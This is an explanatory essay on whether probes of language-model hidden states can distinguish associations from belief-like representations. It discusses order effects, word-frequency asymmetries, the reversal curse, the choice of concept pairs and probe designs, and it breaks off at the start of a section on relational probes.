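# Using probes to tell associations from beliefs inside language models

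## Associations, beliefs and probes

A person's concepts GREEN and TOUCAN can be linked in two different ways. The person may associate them, so that thinking of one tends to bring the other to mind, or may believe that toucans are green. Philosophers have argued since Locke and Hume about how much of thinking association alone can explain. The same question now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers with access to a model can inspect every number it computes. They often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to detect some property from the model's internal activity. Whether probes could reveal which kind of link a model has between two concepts depends on how associations differ from beliefs.

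Unlike an association, a belief can be true or false. The belief that toucans are green is true of the emerald toucanet and false of the toco toucan, which is mostly black. Someone who knows that toco toucans are black may still think of green whenever the bird comes up, perhaps because photographs often show it in the jungle, and no fact about toucans would make this association mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* contrasts association, a causal relation between mental representations, with predication, which ascribes a property or relation to something and concerns how things stand in the world.

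Under the entry's definition, two concepts form an associative structure if, other things being equal, activating either one activates the other with no other psychological state in between. SALT and PEPPER are the standard example. The "no other state" condition excludes a thinker who gets from salt to pepper by consulting a stored rule that links them. Psychologists look for such links by measuring reaction times. People who have just read "mouse" recognise "cursor" as a word faster than they recognise "toaster", which suggests that MOUSE has already activated CURSOR.

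This definition more or less implies that associations are symmetric. Let $a(X, Y)$ be the strength with which X activates Y. The definition requires activation to run both ways, and an association contains only two concepts and a bond, so neither concept has a special role as subject or predicate. On the simplest account of learning, the strength of the bond reflects how often X and Y have occurred together, which is the same whether we start from X or Y. So $a(X, Y) = a(Y, X)$, other things being equal. This proviso matters because, for example, years of hearing "salt and pepper" in that order can make activation stronger in one direction.

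The order of the concepts in a belief usually matters. Swapping the concepts in "toucans are green" gives "green things are toucans", which is false because grass is green. The encyclopedia's example is the pair of thoughts AUDREY WRONGED MAX and MAX WRONGED AUDREY, which share all their concepts but differ in what would make them true and in what a person would do after coming to believe them. A pure associationist, who allows nothing in the mind except associations, has to explain how AUDREY/WRONGED/MAX could differ from the same three concepts in reverse. Even BIRDS FLY is a problem, because BIRDS can reliably make someone think FLY without that person thinking that birds fly. Philosophers call this the problem of predication, and versions of it go back to Kant. Order doesn't matter for every belief, though. If Ann is the spouse of Tom, then Tom is the spouse of Ann.

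Whether a language model can believe anything is controversial, partly because people tend to think of beliefs as states of a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the dispute by using a looser notion, the generalized propositional attitude. A thermostat has one when it represents the temperature as being 60 degrees, whether or not it has a mind. A "belief-like representation" likewise doesn't require a mind. It is an internal state that encodes a claim that can be true or false, and that the model uses as a claim.

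Both halves of that definition matter. Chalmers points out that the concepts KILL and HUMANS could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition the system represents. Finding the whole proposition is still not enough, because a system could represent it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. To use a proposition as a claim, a system must at least draw consequences from it. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, gives the example of someone who believes that if there is smoke there is fire. If that person comes to believe that there is smoke, they will normally infer that there is fire. A mere association between SMOKE and FIRE would also bring fire to mind, but it would do so just as readily if the person heard that there is no smoke.

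### How a probe works

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, and in the usual chatbot design it uses earlier tokens but not later ones. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

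Training adjusts the model to improve these probabilities. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes an imaginary model whose entire training text is the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "sleep", it will predict "furiously". If its developers then continue training it on all of Wikipedia, where "sleep furiously" is rare, it will eventually predict "peacefully" instead. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. No step checks whether a sentence is true. Training might still produce hidden states that encode true-or-false claims, if such states help with prediction, but we would have to examine the model to find out.

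Suppose researchers want to use a probe to find out whether a model's hidden states carry the information that a bird is green. They would proceed roughly as follows.

1. They collect hidden states. They run several hundred bird names through the model, each in the same short sentence, and save the hidden state of the name's last token at one chosen layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.
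2. They label each saved state with a 1 if the bird is green and a 0 if it is not. The labels come from a field guide, so the researchers need to know the right answers in advance.
3. They fit a small classifier to most of the labelled states. For a linear probe, the simplest common kind, the classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability: $\hat{z} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The weights $w$ define the probe vector, the line in the space of hidden states along which the probe reads its property.
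4. They test the classifier on the birds they held back. If it sorts them much better than guessing would, the hidden states at that layer carry information about greenness.

Researchers often repeat this at every layer to see where the information appears. The classifier has to be simple for the result to mean much, because a large enough one could compute the property on its own from almost any input that contains the bird's name. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that limiting probes to simple functions avoids such trivial successes.

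A good probe score means little without something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks how to interpret a score of 87.8, which depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model and its training data. A probe can also score well by detecting a simpler property that correlates with the one being studied. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes probing the hidden states a model computed while reading a programming problem, before it wrote any code, to predict whether its first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone predicted success better than guessing, so a probe on the hidden states could have picked up little besides length. Similarly, a probe for whether a bird species is green might succeed because green species more often have "green" in their names.

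Even if researchers have dealt with all such shortcuts, the probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it. Belinkov explains that this is because researchers train the probe after the model, and fitting the probe doesn't involve the model's own task. He describes two experiments with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at examples that test this. Elazar and colleagues (2021) fitted linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, deleted what the probes had found from the hidden states, and repeated the process with new probes. A high initial probe score did not reliably go with a large loss in the model's ability to predict words after the deletion. More recently, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence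 Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap between what probes can read and what the model uses, this time in small models of nested brackets, where researchers can compute the correct mechanism explicitly.

The bird probe would also have difficulty telling associations from beliefs. Suppose it finds "green" in the hidden state for "toucan", and the model uses that information when it writes about toucans. The model might encode the claim that toucans are green. Or the word "toucan" might have activated the concept GREEN through association, and the probe has detected that active concept. The probe would get the same score in both cases. Chalmers makes the general point that standard probing detects concepts, such as CAT, and that detecting propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat", takes extra work. Researchers therefore need to vary something that affects associations and beliefs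 differently. Order is the natural candidate, given the symmetry thesis.

Probes are also limited because they read hidden states, which hold only what is active while the model processes a particular text. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and Chalmers suggests that the counterpart of such a standing belief in a neural network lies in its weights, the connection strengths set by training. A probe therefore detects the stored link between TOUCAN and GREEN only indirectly, through whatever the prompt activates, and a different prompt might give a different result.

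### Three theses about association

A language model is a neural network, but that doesn't show that its links between concepts are associations. The argument that it does, which would make probing unnecessary, conflates three theses. The first, about construction, is that the network consists of simple units and weighted connections between them. The second, about learning, is that the network gets its weights from exposure to what occurs with what. The third, which is the one at issue, is about storage and says that the network ends up with only a bare association between TOUCAN and GREEN.

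The thesis about construction is trivially true of any neural network, as Gottlieb and colleagues say themselves, although they argue on other grounds that language models, if they think at all, think only by association. But this doesn't tell us whether the thesis about storage is true. A connection in the network joins two units, and a unit is not a concept. TOUCAN is presumably a pattern across a great many units, most of which also take part in other patterns, so knowing that the units have weighted links doesn't tell us how the patterns relate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a network of this kind can implement a classical computer, which manipulates structured symbols according to rules. Many theorists who hold that human thought works by such rules accept that the brain is an associative network, but think it runs a program that isn't associative.

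Next-token training looks a lot like learning by association, but Mandelbaum argues that this kind of learning doesn't always produce associations, and that associations can form in other ways. In the encyclopedia's example, a child's father always makes dinner as soon as he gets home. The child might come to associate the thought that daddy is home with dinner, or might instead learn that if daddy is home then dinner will come soon, which is a proposition and supports inferences. Conversely, people associate ULTERIOR with MOTIVE without any particular history of reward or training, and one bad meal can put someone off a food for years. Mandelbaum concludes that we can't infer associative structure from associative learning, or the reverse, without further evidence.

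Some evidence suggests that training on examples can give a network more than associations. In an experiment cited by the encyclopedia, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained neural networks on many related tasks and found that the networks could then correctly interpret new combinations of familiar elements. Understanding "Max wronged Audrey" after seeing only "Audrey wronged Max" requires much the same ability. Philosophers still dispute whether such networks capture the way human thoughts combine, and the networks had practised on tasks of the relevant kind. The result therefore shows that networks can learn this ability, but it is not much evidence about any ordinary language model.

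The thesis about storage therefore needs its own evidence. Mandelbaum looks at how a link can change. If SALT and PEPPER are merely associated, then meeting salt without pepper often enough will weaken the link, but good arguments against thinking of pepper will not. Gottlieb and colleagues apply the same type of criterion to language models. Symmetry offers separate evidence about how the link behaves as it stands, and probes seem suited to testing for it.

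### Whether a direct test exists

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that uses symmetry in hidden states to decide whether a language model holds an association or a belief. Several studies come close, though their titles can make them sound closer than they are.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) addresses the associative half of the problem by comparing language models' answers on word-association tasks with the similarity of their hidden states for the same words, layer by layer. Answers to a forced-choice task matched the hidden states substantially better than free associations did. The comparison cannot test whether the order of the words matters, because similarity as researchers normally compute it is the same from A to B as from B to A. It also may not separate association from similarity in meaning. According to the encyclopedia, HORSE and ZEBRA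 are close in meaning but need not be associated in the way that DOCTOR and NURSE are.

Studies with "belief" in the title tend to use the word in a different sense. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-9B on sequences from a random process that moves between unseen conditions and emits a token at each step. A "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those conditions after seeing the tokens so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities well from the model's activations, and clearly better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. These probabilities are much more than associations, since the probability that the process is in some condition is the probability that a claim is true. But the experiment involves no pair of concepts to swap. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer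 and colleagues, probes for beliefs in the sense of theory of mind, meaning how a model represents its own mental states and those of others. A probe might find that a model represents what Sally believes about toucans, but that would not show what kind of link the model itself holds between TOUCAN and GREEN.

The closest work is by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They give a model a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and try to decode the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from its activations. A probe that detected only which concepts were active would fail here, because both people and both jobs are active at once and it couldn't tell who has which job. Chalmers explains the method using places of residence instead of jobs. One probe picks out the names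 in the text and another picks out the countries. A further "binding" probe matches each name to a country by checking which hidden states share their values in a particular part of the activation space.

This is good evidence that hidden states can carry something more structured than a set of active concepts, but it is weaker evidence about order than the notation WorksAs(Greg, nurse) suggests. Sharing a value is symmetric, so if Greg's state matches the nurse state, the nurse state also matches Greg's. The order in the decoded proposition comes from the earlier step, in which separate probes sort the names from the jobs, and the reverse order would make no sense anyway. "Audrey wronged Max" would be a harder test, because either person could fill either role and a match between the two states would not show who wronged whom. The propositions also come from text the model has just read,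 whereas its link between TOUCAN and GREEN, whatever kind it is, comes from training.

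## What symmetry and order can show, and which concept pairs to use

Researchers can't tell a belief from an association inside a model just by comparing how strongly TOUCAN brings up GREEN with how strongly GREEN brings up TOUCAN. A difference between the two measurements doesn't show a belief-like representation, because associations can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Equal measurements don't show an association either, because some beliefs are true in either order.

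### Lopsided associations and symmetric beliefs

Associations are symmetric only if other things are equal. The order of learning can make them asymmetric, as with "salt and pepper", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so can the number of associates each concept has. Suppose someone associates TOUCAN only with GREEN, but also associates GREEN with grass, tea, moss and Kermit the Frog. TOUCAN will then activate GREEN faster than GREEN activates TOUCAN, because GREEN's other associates weaken its effect on TOUCAN.

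To see how large this effect could be, suppose each active concept divides one unit of activation equally among its associates. If GREEN is TOUCAN's only associate, TOUCAN passes it the whole unit. If GREEN has twenty associates, it passes only 0.05 back. The link looks twenty times stronger from TOUCAN to GREEN than from GREEN to TOUCAN, even though it is a single association and the person need not believe that toucans are green.

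Beliefs about symmetric relations, such as the belief that Ann's spouse is Tom, cause the opposite problem. *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (Tanchip, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines a relation as symmetric when $R(x, y)$ holds if and only if $R(y, x)$ does. A model could represent the marriage as a claim, draw the right consequences from it, and still treat the two orders of the names alike.

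There are therefore four combinations:

| | Order makes no difference | Order makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Association | DOCTOR and NURSE bring each other to mind equally easily | TOUCAN brings up GREEN more easily than GREEN brings up TOUCAN |
| Belief | Ann is married to Tom | Toucans are green |

Finding that order makes a difference rules out only the left-hand column. It is probably weak evidence of belief, because associations can also be lopsided, and data on how people associate words suggest that lopsided recall is very common.

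### Measuring how lopsided a link is

Psychologists collect such data by showing people a cue word and asking them to name another word freely. Let $P(b \mid a)$ be the share of responses to the cue $a$ that are $b$. The log asymmetry ratio compares the two directions:

$$\text{LAR}(a; b) = \log P(b \mid a) - \log P(a \mid b)$$

It is positive if $a$ brings up $b$ more readily than $b$ brings up $a$, negative if the reverse is true, and zero if each brings up the other equally readily.

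Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, computed this ratio for three large collections of human responses. They used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to label each pair of words with a relation such as "is a" or "part of". Swapping the two words reverses the sign of the ratio, so an average over randomly ordered pairs would be meaningless. They therefore averaged within each relation and kept the words in ConceptNet's order. These are some of their results for Small World of Words, the largest and most recent collection:

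| Relation in ConceptNet | Number of pairs | Average log asymmetry ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ is part of $b$ | 208 | 60.46 |
| $a$ is a $b$ | 1,213 | 47.77 |
| $a$ has the property $b$ | 295 | 34.37 |
| $a$ is located at $b$ | 1,348 | 16.02 |
| $a$ is the opposite of $b$ | 3,075 | 0.01 |
| $a$ is a synonym of $b$ | 2,590 | −15.85 |
| $a$ has a $b$ | 132 | −77.63 |

The averages are far too large to be plain logarithms of response ratios, so only their signs and ranking are safe to interpret. The signs mostly make sense. Parts evoke wholes more readily than the reverse, so "part of" has a positive value and "has a" a negative one. Things evoke their properties more readily than the reverse, as the encyclopedia predicts for TOUCAN and GREEN. Opposites evoke each other almost equally.

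Synonyms are harder to interpret because if one word means the same as another, the reverse is also true, yet people's responses were somewhat lopsided. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ConceptNet's labels partly explain this, since it could list "circle" and "ellipse" either as similar or as a case of "is a". But people's responses would also be lopsided if they recall a symmetric fact more easily when starting from one of the two words.

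These data show that recall is often lopsided, and they probably understate how lopsided it can be, because the analysis left out every pair that people produced in only one direction. We can't tell from the data whether someone who answers "bird" to "toucan" has a bare association or is drawing on the belief that toucans are birds.

The study then compared the human ratios with ratios from language technology of the time. Some came from static embeddings, which give each word one list of numbers whatever the context. Others came from BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For BERT, the researchers found many Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both words, hid one of the two, recorded the probability BERT assigned to it, and combined the results.

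Across about 30,000 pairs from Small World of Words, the average rank correlation with the human ratios was 0.05 for the static embedding word2vec, 0.15 for fastText and 0.41 for GloVe. The smaller version of BERT reached 0.42 and the larger one 0.49. The ratios from Small World of Words themselves correlated at only 0.64 and 0.68 with those from the two older collections on the largest group of pairs, so BERT captured a good part of the human pattern. Larger models weren't reliably better. In a comparison of several similar models on 7,300 pairs, the larger version of ELECTRA did worse than the smaller one on most relations. All of these models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

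The result for GloVe matters more for probing, because of how the researchers calculated it. Write $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for the two words' vectors. They multiplied the vectors together, divided by the length of the cue's vector, and turned the result into a probability by comparing it with the results for all the other words. If $Z_a$ is the total that the cue $a$ gives over all those words, then

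$$\text{LAR}(a; b) = (\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b})\left(\frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}\right) + \log Z_b - \log Z_a$$

The only quantity here that involves both words is $\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}$, which is the same in either order. Everything else, such as vector length, is a property of a single word. So GloVe matched the human asymmetries about as well as the smaller BERT did, without using any information about the direction of the relation between the words. A probe could do the same, and researchers might easily mistake its success for evidence of beliefs.

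### How word frequency creates an asymmetry

Word frequency alone can produce a large log asymmetry ratio. Imagine a corpus of a million passages in which "toucan" occurs in 100, "green" occurs in 8,000, and both occur together in 40. Then

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{toucan}) = \frac{40}{100} = 0.4 \qquad P(\text{toucan} \mid \text{green}) = \frac{40}{8000} = 0.005$$

"Toucan" predicts "green" 80 times as well as "green" predicts "toucan", which gives a log asymmetry ratio of about 4.4 with natural logarithms. But 80 is simply 8,000 divided by 100. In general, if $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of passages with each word and $n_{ab}$ is the number with both,

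$$\frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(a \mid b)} = \frac{n_{ab}/n_a}{n_{ab}/n_b} = \frac{n_b}{n_a}$$

The number of joint occurrences cancels out, so the ratio would still be 80 if the words had occurred together in only 4 passages. Although co-occurrence is symmetric, a system that had learned only how often words occur, alone and together, would still show a strong asymmetry between TOUCAN and GREEN.

We can remove this effect with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

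$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} = \log \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)} = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

"Green" occurs in 0.8% of all passages and in 40% of those with "toucan", so it is 50 times as common there. "Toucan" occurs in 0.01% of all passages and in 0.5% of those with "green", so it is also 50 times as common there. Dividing by each word's overall frequency therefore removes the asymmetry between 40% and 0.5%.

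The BERT results above probably include some of this frequency effect. Zhang and colleagues weighted each paragraph by one divided by the number of paragraphs containing the cue. Their ratio for BERT therefore contains $\log n_b - \log n_a$ regardless of what the model predicts, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ now count paragraphs instead of passages.

Pointwise mutual information is always symmetric, so it can't detect order by itself, but it can help correct for frequency. Researchers can take a model's log asymmetry ratio and subtract $\log P(b) - \log P(a)$, estimating these two probabilities from prompts that mention neither concept. For counts from a single corpus, the remainder is always zero. For a language model it need not be, because the probabilities for the two directions come from different prompts and may be inconsistent. A nonzero remainder would mean that order matters for some reason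 besides frequency, but that reason could still be the order in which the model learned the pair. Even if "salt" and "pepper" were equally common, "salt and pepper" would still be a more familiar phrase than "pepper and salt".

### Order of recall and order of content

Research on how language models handle reversed facts seems to treat this evidence in the opposite way from philosophers of association, who consider working equally well in both directions typical of associations. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A", and said that on one view this is "a basic failure of logical deduction". *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes the failure to suggest that models learn "shallow, directional associations rather than robust,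 symmetrical relationships". This literature counts a link that works only one way as a mere association, and one that works both ways as understanding. A researcher who found a strong effect of order could therefore cite the philosophers to conclude that the model has a belief, or the reversal research to conclude that it doesn't.

The conflict disappears once we separate two kinds of order. The order of recall is which concept we start from and which we have to produce. The order of content is which concept plays which role in the claim. "Max is the father of Leo" and "Leo is the son of Max" have the same order of content, because Max is the father in both, but they mention the two people in opposite orders. "Leo is the father of Max" changes the order of content, and is false if the first two sentences are true.

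The reversal curse concerns recall. Berglund and colleagues point out that people also find recall harder in one direction. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, but we still believe that M comes before N. Their models did much worse and, in the main experiment, couldn't generalise to the reverse order at all, but this shows only that they couldn't retrieve the fact when prompted in that order. The symmetry thesis also concerns recall, since it is about which concept activates which. The problem of predication is about content. AUDREY WRONGED MAX and MAX WRONGED AUDREY differ in who did the wronging, whichever person comes to mind first.

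Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment that separates the two. They trained small language models on invented family facts such as "A is the father of B" and then asked questions of three kinds:

- "A is the father of who?" starts from A and asks for B, as the training sentence does.
- "Who is the son of A?" also starts from A and asks for B, but requires the model to know how "son" relates to "father".
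- "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation word, but starts from B and asks for A.

The models did far better on questions that followed the order of the training text than on those that reversed it. Difficulty with inverse relations doesn't explain this, since it should have made the question about the son hard. Symmetric relations such as "friend" also showed about the same drop as inverse pairs such as "father" and "son". This is strong evidence against that explanation, because a symmetric relation has no separate inverse to misunderstand. When the training text gave facts in both orders, as it did for people's jobs, the gap almost vanished. So recall order can have a large effect even in a model that handles the content correctly. The experiment used template sentences and models trained from scratch, and did not test for the same gap in an ordinary pretrained model.

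We should also check the other possibility, that a model which recalls a fact from both ends has merely associated the two things. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Suppose "less dangerous than" expresses the inverse relation. We can then build four prompts from this one fact:

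| | Completion that keeps the content | Completion that swaps the content |
|---|---|---|
| Start from femp | "femp are more dangerous than…" glon | "femp are less dangerous than…" glon |
| Start from glon | "glon are less dangerous than…" femp | "glon are more dangerous than…" femp |

A bare association between FEMP and GLON would make a model produce the other creature in all four cases. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the bottom row. They trained models to fill in either creature, and on held-out comparisons of this kind, one model answered 60.2% of reversed prompts correctly and another 16.7%. Neither ever gave the original creature when the prompt swapped the content, as in "glon are more dangerous than…". This is stronger evidence against a bare association for the first model, because the second rarely produced the right creature even when it should have. At least one model could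 therefore recall comparisons starting from either creature without mixing up which was more dangerous.

For our purposes, the useful comparison in this table is between the columns. A difference between the rows shows only that it is easier to start from one end of the link.

Researchers also need to swap the content correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that exchanging A and B is not always a valid reversal. If training presents $A\,R\,B$, the valid reverse is $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse relation. When a test swaps "toucans are green" into "green things are toucans", the model is right to reject the second sentence, so the rejection does not show a failure to reverse the fact.

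### Choosing the pairs

TOUCAN and GREEN are a poor pair for an actual experiment. "Green" is much more common than "toucan", GREEN has many more associates, and "toucan" is a noun for a bird while "green" is an adjective for a colour. A probe could use any of these differences to tell the two orders apart.

Pairs work better when both concepts come from the same category, such as two people, two animals or two cities, and the words are similarly frequent. If neither word is more than twice as common as the other, frequency can contribute at most about 0.7 to the log asymmetry ratio, compared with 4.4 in the toucan example. Researchers can also match generality by counting how many different responses people give to each word in a collection such as Small World of Words. "Hawks hunt snakes" would work much better than "toucans are green", because both concepts are animals and either could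 be the hunter. Generality can't be matched for pairs like TULIP and FLOWER, because a category is always more general than its members. For these pairs, researchers should put the general concept first in half of the sentences and report the results separately.

The pairs should also cover different kinds of relation. With a symmetric relation such as "is married to", swapping the two people doesn't change the content, so any difference a probe finds must have some other source. These pairs show how much of the effect in other pairs might come from frequency, wording or order of recall. Tanchip and colleagues provide a starting list of 20 symmetric verbs, including "marry", "meet" and "collaborate", and 20 asymmetric ones, including "chase", "follow" and "hit". But the verb alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is symmetric. They cite earlier work in which people judged "John met Mark"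 to be symmetric but "My sister met Meryl Streep" not to be. In their own study, they showed people 400 sentences alongside reversed versions and asked how much the meaning had changed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers could check their sentences the same way before probing.

"Is similar to" is a bad choice of symmetric relation because people's similarity judgments can depend on the order of comparison. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, mention the classic finding that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. They found a similar effect when people compared relationships. Of 500 comparisons presented in both orders, 77 received significantly different ratings, when chance alone would produce about 25. For example, people rated the similarity of "hairdresser : comb" and "pitcher : baseball" at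 an average of 6.10 out of 7 in that order, but 4.84 in the reverse order. A language model trained on people's writing may well have picked up such asymmetries.

We should expect the order of content to matter most in one-way relations, such as "is the capital of" and "is the father of", where swapping the concepts makes a true claim false. Researchers should avoid relations such as "loves" unless they know the truth in both directions, because Ann can love Tom whether or not he loves her. They should include one-way relations even if they already have results for inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested whether models could infer the son from the father, but not whether the models knew that a father can't also be his son's son.

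For each one-way fact, it helps to include the inverse wording as well. Let $s$ be a probe's score for a sentence. The order gap, meaning the score for one order of content minus the score for the other, is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gap} = {} & \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(\text{Max is the father of Leo}) + s(\text{Leo is the son of Max})\right] \\
& - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s(\text{Leo is the father of Max}) + s(\text{Max is the son of Leo})\right]
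\end{aligned}$$

Each half mentions Max first once and Leo first once, and each uses "father" once and "son" once. If the effects of mention order, word frequency and the associations of individual words are additive, they cancel out when the halves are compared, and only the difference in content remains.

A few pairs should combine a strong link with a false claim. Chen and colleagues used a public dataset of 3,218 word pairs covering 79 relations. Some are "non-attribute" relations, with examples such as "fire : cold" and "corpse : life". FIRE can easily bring COLD to mind, but hardly anyone believes that fire is cold. If a probe scores "fire is cold" as high as "fire is hot", it is probably detecting that the concepts are related.

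Researchers should also write down what each hypothesis predicts before they look at any hidden states. Otherwise, as the two literatures show, they could explain almost any effect of order as a sign of belief or as a sign of association. The predictions might look like this, where swapping the roles means keeping the same starting concept but giving it the other role in the claim:

| Hypothesis | Swap the roles in a one-way relation | Swap the roles in a symmetric relation | Start from the other concept, same content |
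|---|---|---|---|
| Even association | No change | No change | No change |
| Lopsided association | No change | No change | Score changes |
| Memory of an exact sentence | Score drops | Score drops | Score drops |
| Content available from one end | Score drops | No change | Score drops |
| Content available from both ends | Score drops | No change | No change |

The first two columns together can separate associations from content, but the last column alone can't, since a change fits three of the hypotheses and no change fits the other two. A model that had only memorised "Ann is married to Tom" would do worse on "the person married to Ann is…", although the fact is the same, whereas a model that had encoded the content would not. Researchers should decide in advance how large a gap in the symmetric pairs would make them discard the whole test. If the probe separates "Ann is married to Tom"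 from "Tom is married to Ann" as well as it separates a true claim about fatherhood from a false one, it is not measuring the order of content.

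## Choosing a probe that can register order

Even with well-chosen pairs, a probe's formula can determine the result regardless of what the model has learned. Some probes always give both orders of a pair the same score, and others almost always give them different scores. We can tell which kind a probe is by swapping the two concepts in its formula and seeing what changes.

Suppose researchers run "Max" and "Leo" through a model in separate prompts and save a hidden state for each, $a$ for Max and $b$ for Leo. A probe for fatherhood gives the pair a score $f(a, b)$, which should be high if Max is Leo's father. The order gap is $f(a, b) - f(b, a)$.

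### Probes that settle the answer in advance

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is common in tests of association, including tests for stereotypes in word embeddings, and it can show how strongly two concepts are related. But it can't register order, because it relies on multiplication, which gives the same result in either order. The order gap is therefore zero for every pair and every model, so finding that the link between TOUCAN and GREEN is symmetric by this measure is not evidence about the model.

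A linear probe on the difference between the two states has the opposite problem. Without a bias term, swapping the concepts reverses the sign of its score:

$$f(a, b) = w \cdot (a - b) \qquad f(b, a) = w \cdot (b - a) = -f(a, b)$$

If such a probe gives "Max is Leo's father" a probability of 80%, it has to give "Leo is Max's father" 20%. That happens to suit fatherhood, which runs only one way. But the same kind of probe trained on marriages can't give 80% to both "Ann is married to Tom" and "Tom is married to Ann", because the only probability it can give to both is 50%. So a large order gap from this probe isn't evidence that the model treats a relation as one-way.

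Adding a bias term $k$ lets the probe accept both orders, but the order gap is still $2w \cdot (a - b)$. Since $w \cdot (a - b) = w \cdot a - w \cdot b$, the probe in effect assigns each person a number and subtracts one from the other, as if we judged fatherhood by comparing ages. Suppose Leo has a son, Sam, whose state is $c$. Without the bias term, $f(a, c) = f(a, b) + f(b, c)$. So if the probe correctly accepts Max as Leo's father and Leo as Sam's, it will give an even higher score to Max as Sam's father, although he is Sam's grandfather.

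Researchers can instead give the probe both states side by side, with separate weights for each:

$$f(a, b) = w_1 \cdot a + w_2 \cdot b + k$$

This looks more flexible, because the probe can look for different things in the father and the son. But the order gap is

$$\begin{aligned}
f(a, b) - f(b, a) &= w_1 \cdot a + w_2 \cdot b - w_1 \cdot b - w_2 \cdot a \\
&= (w_1 - w_2) \cdot (a - b)
\end{aligned}$$

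which again compares the two concepts on a single scale. For "tulips are flowers", that scale might simply measure how general a word is. The probe would prefer "tulips are flowers" to "flowers are tulips", as it should, but it might also accept "hammers are flowers".

We can prove that this probe can't learn who belongs with whom. Say that Max is Leo's father and Hugo is Finn's. Whatever the weights are,

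$$f(\text{Max}, \text{Leo}) + f(\text{Hugo}, \text{Finn}) = f(\text{Max}, \text{Finn}) + f(\text{Hugo}, \text{Leo})$$

because both sides contain the same two fathers and the same two sons. If both true pairs score above some threshold, at least one of the mismatched pairs must score above it too.

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, found this failure in classifiers trained on static word embeddings to recognise pairs in which one word implies the other, such as "cat" and "animal". The classifiers had mostly learned which words tend to name categories. Levy and colleagues recombined words from the true pairs into mismatched ones, such as "banana" and "animal", and the classifiers accepted these about 0.94 times as often as true pairs across the datasets and settings. On four of the five datasets, a classifier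 given only the second word scored within five points of the best classifier on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

Keeping the test words out of the training data doesn't solve this. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers may learn which regions of the embedding space contain general words, so that training on "device" helps them accept "appliance". Levy and colleagues had already kept the training and test words separate when they compared their classifiers with ones that saw only the second word. When they added the similarity between the two words, $a \cdot b$, the classifiers accepted mismatched pairs only about 0.62 times as often as true ones, though overall performance improved little. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) also proposes features that multiply the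 two words' embeddings. All these studies used static embeddings, but the same algebra applies to hidden states from separate prompts. Any test set should therefore include mismatched pairs as well as reversed ones.

### Probes that model a relation

Other probes start with a hypothesis about how a relation connects the state of its subject, $s$, with the state of its object, $o$. In "the capital of France is Paris", FRANCE is the subject and PARIS is the object.

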